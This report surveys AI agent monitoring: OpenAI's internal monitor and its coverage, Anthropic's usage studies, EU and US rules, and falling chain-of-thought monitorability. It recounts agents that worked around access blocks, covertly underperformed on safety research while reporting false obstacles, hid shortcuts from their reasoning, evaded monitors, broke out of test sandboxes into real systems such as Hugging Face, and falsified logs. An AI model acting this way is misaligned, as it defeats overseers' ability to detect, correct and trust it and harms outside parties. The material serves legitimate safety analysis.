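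The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. When the monitor flags a rejected application, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as computers. Security teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend watching high-stakes agents closely and recording less about agents with low-stakes tasks, such as summarising meetings. They think companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets instead of risks.

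### Live blocking and later review

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down. If each check takes two seconds, a job with 300 actions takes ten minutes longer. False alarms are more disruptive. If the monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, a 300-action job will stop three times on average, and only about one job in 20 will finish without a false alarm (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Somebody has to be available to restart the others, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alone.

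Even a live monitor can let harmful actions through. METR described a simple version in which one AI system reviews each action that another proposes and pauses the work if the action looks harmful. The Indian Express reports that METR identified several ways this could fail. A harmful action might never reach the monitor, fall outside its criteria or go undetected, or a human reviewer might wrongly approve it.

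Reviewing a job after it finishes doesn't slow the agent, and the monitor can read the whole job at once, which helps when each step looks harmless and only the sequence is suspicious. But the agent may already have done damage before the review. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

A company can combine the two by blocking only the actions it could not undo. These seem to be rare. Anthropic studied its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Checking only those would take little work, provided the software can recognise them. A list of dangerous commands will not be enough, because deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and reading a confidential file is harmless until the agent sends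 the contents elsewhere.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a monitor in regular use. It covers coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff, which are important to monitor because they may have access to the code and documents behind the company's safeguards. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's strongest models, to read the complete record of each session, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned any problem a category and a severity, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. People saw only the sessions it flagged, which limited the intrusion on employees' privacy.

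In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real work triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million runs, there was about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, and fewer excluding the deliberate provocations.

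These figures include only what the monitor flagged, so a count of zero puts an upper limit on how often something happens only if the monitor would have detected it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real work. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is a good sign but a fairly easy test, since those cases were obvious enough for a busy person to notice.

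In one session, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways to get around it. It disguised suspicious content and split a forbidden operation into smaller steps so that none would stand out, then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior. After the company changed them, similar cases became less frequent but did not stop. This partly supports the optimists' argument that wide use reveals faults, which developers then fix.

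Unusually, OpenAI also reported the monitor's coverage. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly from custom setups and agents running on local machines. Out of 20 million runs, that could still be nearly 20,000, or about 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Problems could also be more common in those runs than in the monitored ones, because a custom setup may lack other restrictions too.

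The figure of more than 99.9% covers only OpenAI's standard internal use of coding agents. It doesn't include customers' agents or agents under test, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July. From September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents in which its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including government websites. The Indian Express reports that the company was searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to find out how far the breaches went, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search was through records of uses that the 99.9% figure doesn't cover.

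Even so, coverage inside the largest developers has probably risen. OpenAI's monitor had been running for only five months when the company described it, and in June Google DeepMind published a plan for monitoring its internal agents. Srikumar and Nguyen note Google's warning that containing and overseeing such agents would take "increasingly costly measures". But the plan does not show how much of its agents' work Google has since monitored, and no other large developer seems to have released a coverage figure like OpenAI's.

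### Clio and the study of agents' autonomy

Anthropic has put more emphasis on learning how people outside the company use its models. In 2024, it introduced Clio, a system for studying conversations without having staff read them. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude names each group. An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked for help with wedding speeches, but would not see any of the speeches. Clio omits groups with too few people, because they could reveal who the users were.

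The rule that hides small groups also makes the method unsuitable for finding rare problems. If one customer's agent does something alarming that no other agent has done, the incident will normally be missing from the results. Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and detail. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio cannot show what users intend or the full effects of AI on society, and that the patterns it finds may not apply to other companies' products.

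For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to study a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and judged which safeguards applied. By its estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval, and 73% had a person involved in some way.

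Neither percentage measures how much agent activity is monitored. An agent with limited permissions may have nobody watching it, and the person who typed the original request may not be following the work. Anthropic also checked manually and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company treats these estimates as upper limits. But a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample counts calls rather than jobs, so it gives more weight to agents that take many steps.

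People were less involved in harder tasks. They took some part in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for highly complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. This may be partly because approving every step of a long job is tedious. People with difficult jobs to delegate may also be more experienced and more willing to leave an agent alone.

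Anthropic could study whole sessions in Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but change from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

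This is plausible, but interruptions are only a rough measure of how closely users watch. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but in the 91% of turns without one, the user may have been following closely or not watching at all.

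The same study contains one of the few measurements of human attention over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, though it later declined somewhat. If an agent made a serious mistake in the first minute of such a long turn, a monitor like OpenAI's might not flag it until more than an hour later.

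Automated monitoring may therefore be spreading while people check fewer of an agent's individual actions. Anthropic advises against laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its usage figures support the claim about speed better than the claim about safety, because they show that people stop approving each action but don't measure how many harmful actions are missed once they stop.

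Anthropic later used privacy-preserving analysis on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Companies learn a lot about ordinary use from this sort of research, which is meant to describe what people do. But a system that has to catch a particular agent in a particular act needs access to that agent's record.

### How far monitoring has spread

The best government source on companies that use AI without building it is the NIST report by Rao and colleagues. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, academics and companies. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few settled methods. Workshop participants did not know what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. One participant said many organisations do not check whether others are adapting their models to produce illegal material.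 The report does not give the percentage of organisations that monitor their systems, and most of the growth in agents came after the workshops.

Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on society. A survey that simply asked companies whether they monitor their AI would therefore be misleading, because a company that gets an alert when its chatbot goes offline could truthfully say yes, and so could a company that examines every action its agents take.

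Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual jobs.

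These figures describe what a product lets its users see. A developer may keep much fuller records, and a customer may never open the records a product provides. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the findings, so the count may miss some features. The team changed the criteria for inclusion so much after the 2024 edition that comparing the two editions would not show a trend.

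A website's owner can keep track of visiting agents only if they identify themselves. Of the 30 agents in the index, seven published stable details that would let a website recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If an agent that looks like a person does damage on a website, the owner may have a log of every step and still be unable to tell from it that an AI system was responsible.

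Investors expect demand for monitoring to grow. Inc. Russia reports that the start-ups Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Y Combinator, an American investor in young companies, has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents. The article gives no source for the figure of 106, and Y Combinator's own lists do not confirm it. In June 2026, Y Combinator (2026) listed 15 companies under "Monitoring", including PagerDuty, which dates from 2010 and alerts companies to all kinds of computer failures. Another Y Combinator list had 53 companies under "AIOps", a loose label that included a business for finding idle computer chips. Together, the two lists contain at most 68 companies. The figure of 106 may come from a later count or a broader category, but it is not well enough supported to cite as established.

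Even a reliable count would measure how many tools are available, not how much they are used. Bratton, in *‘Guardian’ Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue*, reports that ServiceNow and various start-ups are developing AI that monitors and stops other agents. These products can be laborious to set up, according to Bratton, because the customer has to connect them to each agent. Some companies will buy a monitor and connect it to only some of their agents.

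AI use is also growing, so more monitoring does not necessarily mean that a larger share of use is monitored. Suppose companies monitored one million of two million agent jobs last year and three million of ten million this year. Monitoring would have tripled, but coverage would have fallen from 50% to 30%. Something like this could be happening. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can take action, for example by editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

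Companies almost certainly monitor more AI activity in total than they did two years ago, but it is unknown whether a typical agent's job is more likely to be reviewed. At OpenAI, the share of internal coding work under monitoring was close to its maximum by March 2026.

### What the law requires

Laws could make coverage both wider and easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on logging, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or mark exams. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents are usually not in this group. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

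California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier models and focus on catastrophic risks and serious incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary.

| Rule | Who has to act | Main requirement | Start or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build systems that record events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
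| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same |
| Article 26 | Organisations that use the systems | Monitor them and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same |
| Article 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on how systems perform in use | Same in practice |
| Article 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Same in practice |
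| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part of the EU AI Act from the postponed rules, but they will cover few systems until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect. Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. This requirement matters more for frontier models than Articles 72 and 73 do, but it does not require providers to monitor any particular share of their models' use.

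SB 53 is unusual in covering what happens inside AI companies. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A developer must report when a model deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. However, the law doesn't set a minimum level of monitoring, and a developer that monitors less will discover fewer incidents to report.

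*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls at the accord's six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards include logging and coverage, outside auditors could check figures that so far only the companies have been able to produce. Otherwise, a company could meet the deadline without monitoring more than it does now.

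### Gaps in coverage

Developers cannot monitor some uses of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without sending any records to the company that made it. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in one of the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The organisation running the model can keep its own logs, and a hospital or bank may do so very thoroughly, but a person who wants to misuse a model is unlikely to install a monitor. Nobody can measure the total amount of private use worldwide.

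Employees create a similar gap when they use personal accounts instead of the approved assistant. Blocking other services on work computers brings some of this use back under monitoring, but it may also lead people to use their phones instead.

Other gaps come from contracts in which AI providers agree not to keep some business customers' prompts and replies. The provider can still monitor these conversations without logging them, by running an automatic check while the model is answering. But if someone discovers a new kind of misbehaviour in November, the provider can't search those customers' conversations from October to see whether it had already happened. For most other customers, that search is possible in principle for as long as the provider keeps the data.

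Even complete records may be split among several companies. Suppose an airline buys a booking agent from a software firm, which built it on Anthropic's API. Anthropic receives the requests to its model, the software firm knows which tools the agent used, and the airline can see which tickets changed. If the agent issues hundreds of wrong refunds, each company has only part of the explanation. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session of an agent's work, so it can judge each action only on its own. This seriously limits its ability to detect a harmful sequence of steps that each look harmless.

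The problem grows when agents from different companies deal with one another. One company's purchasing agent might negotiate with another's sales agent while each company monitors its own. Arora told The Indian Express that good tools do not yet exist for monitoring interactions that span two organisations. A shared log format would help, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue for one that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. The companies would still have to agree to exchange their logs.

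Companies may have good reasons not to share their logs. Logs of AI use can contain medical questions, trade secrets and passwords, and Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid a company to share personal data without consent. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal whose agent it was. A larger collection of logs is also a more attractive target for thieves, so a company could reasonably keep less data, even though it would then find fewer of its agents' mistakes.

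Storage and computing costs also limit logging. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and message between its agents. One remedy from network security is to record a sample, such as one data packet in every thousand. Sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but it can miss rare events. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 jobs, a company that runs ten million jobs a year will have about 100 cases. If it logs one job in a thousand, it has only about a 10% chance of recording any of them.

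## Whether monitors can still see what models are doing

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, for customers as well as its own staff, and that this took significant computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors did not flag the behaviour, according to OpenAI's findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden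 checklist when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when it described the work as safety research.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI knows of no evidence that Astra did this strategically, and suggests that it judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. The monitors missed the problem even though they had the full record, and people found it by judging the work itself.

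### Why written reasoning helps a monitor

The best-known case for reading a model's reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations. They argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. In a model with 100 layers, a calculation can go through only about 100 steps in a row before it reaches the last layer. To continue, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the first layer. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory, like paper for a person doing long division.

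This argument shows only that the model must write something. People can usually read what it writes because models first learn from human text and keep using words in roughly the ordinary way. Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't need. For example, some wrote "Let's hack" before cheating. But monitors can rely less on these habits than on reasoning the model has to write out, because a model can lose the habits without becoming less capable.

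Korbak and colleagues gave several reasons why models might stop reasoning in readable text. Much longer reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift from readable English. A developer might reward reasoning that is short or looks harmless, which could train the model to leave things out. Even training that rewards only the final answer can affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. New designs might let models think at length without writing any of it down.

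The paper also accepts that some harmful acts need little thought, and that written reasoning can look innocent when the model did the important reasoning without writing it down. It therefore recommends reading the chain of thought as one safeguard among several. It says developers should test how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them before release, for example by going back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show users the full reasoning. Showing it could let users report problems, but would also put companies under pressure to make the reasoning look respectable.

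### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) is the most thorough attempt at such tests. It describes 13 evaluations in 24 settings, in which a monitor has to work out some fact about what a model did, and divides the evaluations into three kinds.

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor detects its effect on the model's answer. For example, testers might add a hint to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer B. Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for about 60% of the B answers given with the hint ((50 − 20)/50), though nobody can tell which ones. The monitor gets a perfect recall score if it reports the hint's influence in at least that share of those B answers.

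Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of those routes. Outcome-property tests concern something that can be checked from the result. In one, the model gets a programming task that supposedly cannot be completed without cheating, so if its program passes, the monitor should find signs that the model decided to cheat.

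The score for the monitor is:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and doesn't flag 99% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79.

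Guan and colleagues chose this formula because a more common score, F1, changes with how often the model misbehaves. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of the bad runs and 99% of the good ones. If half of 10,000 runs are bad, its F1 is 0.99. If only 100 are bad, it raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.66. F1 would therefore make a better-behaved model seem harder to monitor, even though the monitor was just as good at telling good runs from bad. OpenAI's score is 0.98 in both cases.

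That makes it suitable for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much work is left for human reviewers. If one run in 10,000 is bad, the same monitor still scores 0.98 but raises about 100 false alarms for every real case.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In these tests, most reasoning models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and one that saw all three generally did best. But there were weak spots, such as very low monitorability in a test of whether models reason openly about flattering a user.

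Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models with a 100-fold range in the computing power used for initial training. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing power to produce its answers and was slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

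Asking a model questions afterwards also helped monitors. When OpenAI asked a model whether it had used a hint, for example, the reasoning it wrote before replying was more informative to a monitor than the reply.

OpenAI also tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability did not fall much on average. But on certain tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, they wrote less as training went on, and monitorability fell.

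### Problems with the tests

OpenAI released most of the test material in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to remove questions where chance variation obscures the effect of the hint. Outside researchers then tried the tests on three small open models and found that, on average, the filter kept only 16% to 24% of the questions in two of the sets and 5% or less in the third. It also kept different questions for different models, so two models with different scores may have been tested on different questions.

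Process tests can also understate how monitorable a model is. If a model finds a valid solution that isn't on the experts' list, the test counts this as a failure of monitoring, even if the model explains the solution perfectly. As models get better at mathematics, they should find more of these solutions, which could make them appear to become less monitorable even if they haven't.

Some of the programming tasks meant to be impossible could be solved. Each task required a program far shorter than a known solution. In one case the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but a DeepSeek model wrote a working program in 93. A monitor that correctly reported no cheating there would be marked wrong. In another task, the limit was 20 characters. The model treated this as a typing error and raised the limit to 2,000, which broke the rules but was hardly malicious.

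The critics' broadest objection is that only outcome-property tests measure whether misbehaviour can be detected. A model might mention every hint it used and still not mention sabotage. Guan and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that scores on harmless tasks were related to scores on misbehaviour for the models they tested, but OpenAI accepts that the link to failures in real use is an open question. The scores are more useful for noticing a large decline from one model to the next than for estimating how much misbehaviour a monitor will catch once a model is deployed.

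### The decline during 2026

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It had just begun to publish a measure of how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. In one task, a model has to answer a question about genetics without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 succeeded at such tasks 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, instructed to avoid the term "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. OpenAI took these failures as good news because a model with so little control probably can't keep a plan out of its reasoning either.

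Six months later, the results were different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The increase across these three models is far too large to be measurement error. GPT-5.4's 0.3% is not comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

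The change also cast doubt on the theory that reinforcement learning reduces models' control over their reasoning. In the March study, it had reduced that control by more than a factor of ten, but *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. The paper also found that models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning if they predict text better or have certain design changes. Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that sends a token through the same layers more than once, though OpenAI thinks this accounts for little of the decline. The paper concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

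AISI reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The clearest trend is that models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI rates each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says earlier models could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes, while Astra could solve those rated at up to about 40 minutes.

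An estimate like this could be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training, a possibility AISI raised about its first result for the model. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different, broader set of tasks and estimated that the limit was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of them. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their estimate for Astra is right, the loss of visible reasoning was one of the year's less predictable developments.

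AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to do this in its tests, and has no figures on how often they do it unprompted in real use.

Models also pay more attention to being observed. In 96% of the runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is present. A monitor may therefore have higher recall in a test that never mentions monitoring than in a company whose agents all know they are monitored.

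Developers agree with AISI. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI says the same of Astra. In tests, the companies' newest models can sometimes evade monitors of their reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and his summary of Google's report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. These admissions are somewhat credible because the companies had reasons not to make them. Neither company has published an estimate of how much real misbehaviour its monitors now miss.

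### Google's training accident

Visible misbehaviour can fall faster than misbehaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

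The model could avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training strengthens whatever brings a higher reward, so penalizing the written reasoning encourages both.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts before the accident, and that the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken. It would then have mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. A 61% fall in the number mentioned leaves 346. If those are 63.6% of the new total, the model took about 545 shortcuts and left about 198 unmentioned.

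| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 346 | −61% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 198 | +77% |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 545 | −46% |

Under these assumptions, the model did improve, but by less than its reasoning suggested, and it more often took shortcuts that a reader of its reasoning would miss. A monitor that relied entirely on admissions in the reasoning would have caught 64% of the shortcuts, down from 89%.

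If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, the result is worse, because unmentioned shortcuts would have risen by 252 per 1,000 tasks. Total shortcuts would also have risen unless the model had initially discussed shortcuts openly in more than about 41% of its tasks (0.252/0.61). Under either reading, a developer who counted only admitted shortcuts would have overestimated how well the training worked.

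Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This can be hard to avoid, and OpenAI has also graded reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's conclusion that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Accidental grading therefore doesn't always do as much damage as it did at Google, but developers have to check each case.

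Developers could also create a weaker version of the same pressure without training on the reasoning directly. If they read each new model's reasoning to find faults and then repair them, the models that pass may increasingly be those whose faults don't appear in their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned of this in 2025. It is a real drawback of the repairs that optimists rely on, though leaving known faults in place would usually be worse.

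### What monitors can still use

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, although it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Tens of minutes of a student's work is a lot for a model to do unaided, but an agent's job may involve days of human work. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and Gemini 4 Argon did worse on hard tasks when it concealed its reasoning. Long, complicated schemes should therefore remain easier to detect than brief ones.

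How reassuring this is depends on the type of harm. An act that takes no planning, such as deleting the wrong folder, still shows up in the command log, but careless work leaves neither a plan nor a suspicious command, as OpenAI found with Astra's safety research. The 40-minute limit comes from self-contained mathematics problems and may not apply to an agent that has to learn about its surroundings as it works. If the limit keeps rising, fewer harmful tasks will need written reasoning.

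Developers can recover some visibility, at extra expense, by using a smaller model that reasons for longer or by questioning a model after it finishes. The December 2025 experiments support both methods, but they tested models that had much less control over their reasoning than Astra has.

A monitor could also examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes each token. Researchers can train a small program to distinguish honest from deceptive runs, using activations from runs they have already labelled. The program can then check new runs without relying on what the model writes. OpenAI is investigating this approach, and Inc. Russia reports that the company Goodfire already sells a product based on it. Goodfire claims its product is harder to fool than a monitor of outward behaviour, but that claim needs independent tests.

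Activation monitors are trained on known examples, so they may miss a new kind of misbehaviour, and a monitor trained on one model may not work on the next. Taylor and colleagues recommended in May that developers invest in such methods as a fallback, but in December AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". Most customers cannot run an activation monitor on a closed model, because the developer gives them only its outputs.

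## What incident records show

An incident can reveal a problem that a company's monitors missed, because the people harmed may notice the damage themselves. This happened more than once in 2026. The year's incident records are good evidence of what surprised developers and how long they took to find out, but much weaker evidence of how often AI systems misbehave.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

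In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or each other. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they got online on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for help with the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

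Hugging Face was the first to notice the activity. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped it when the two companies made contact about it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

An OpenAI security tool raised an alert on 19 July, and by 20 July investigators had connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its role. The agents' later actions against OpenAI's own network triggered the alert, so it would not have gone off if they had stopped on 13 July.

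OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, they found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the faults they knew about and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

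The monitoring tools did raise alarms. The failure came afterward, when someone needed to understand the alarms and tell the people who could stop the work.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist independently investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the limits of the test but joined in anyway, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The main weakness in this case was incomplete monitoring rather than the models' ability to hide what they were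 doing.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so that part relies on the company's own account. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale, so even a complete log may be partly false.

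### Anthropic's search of its old tests

The break-in led Anthropic to begin a review of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

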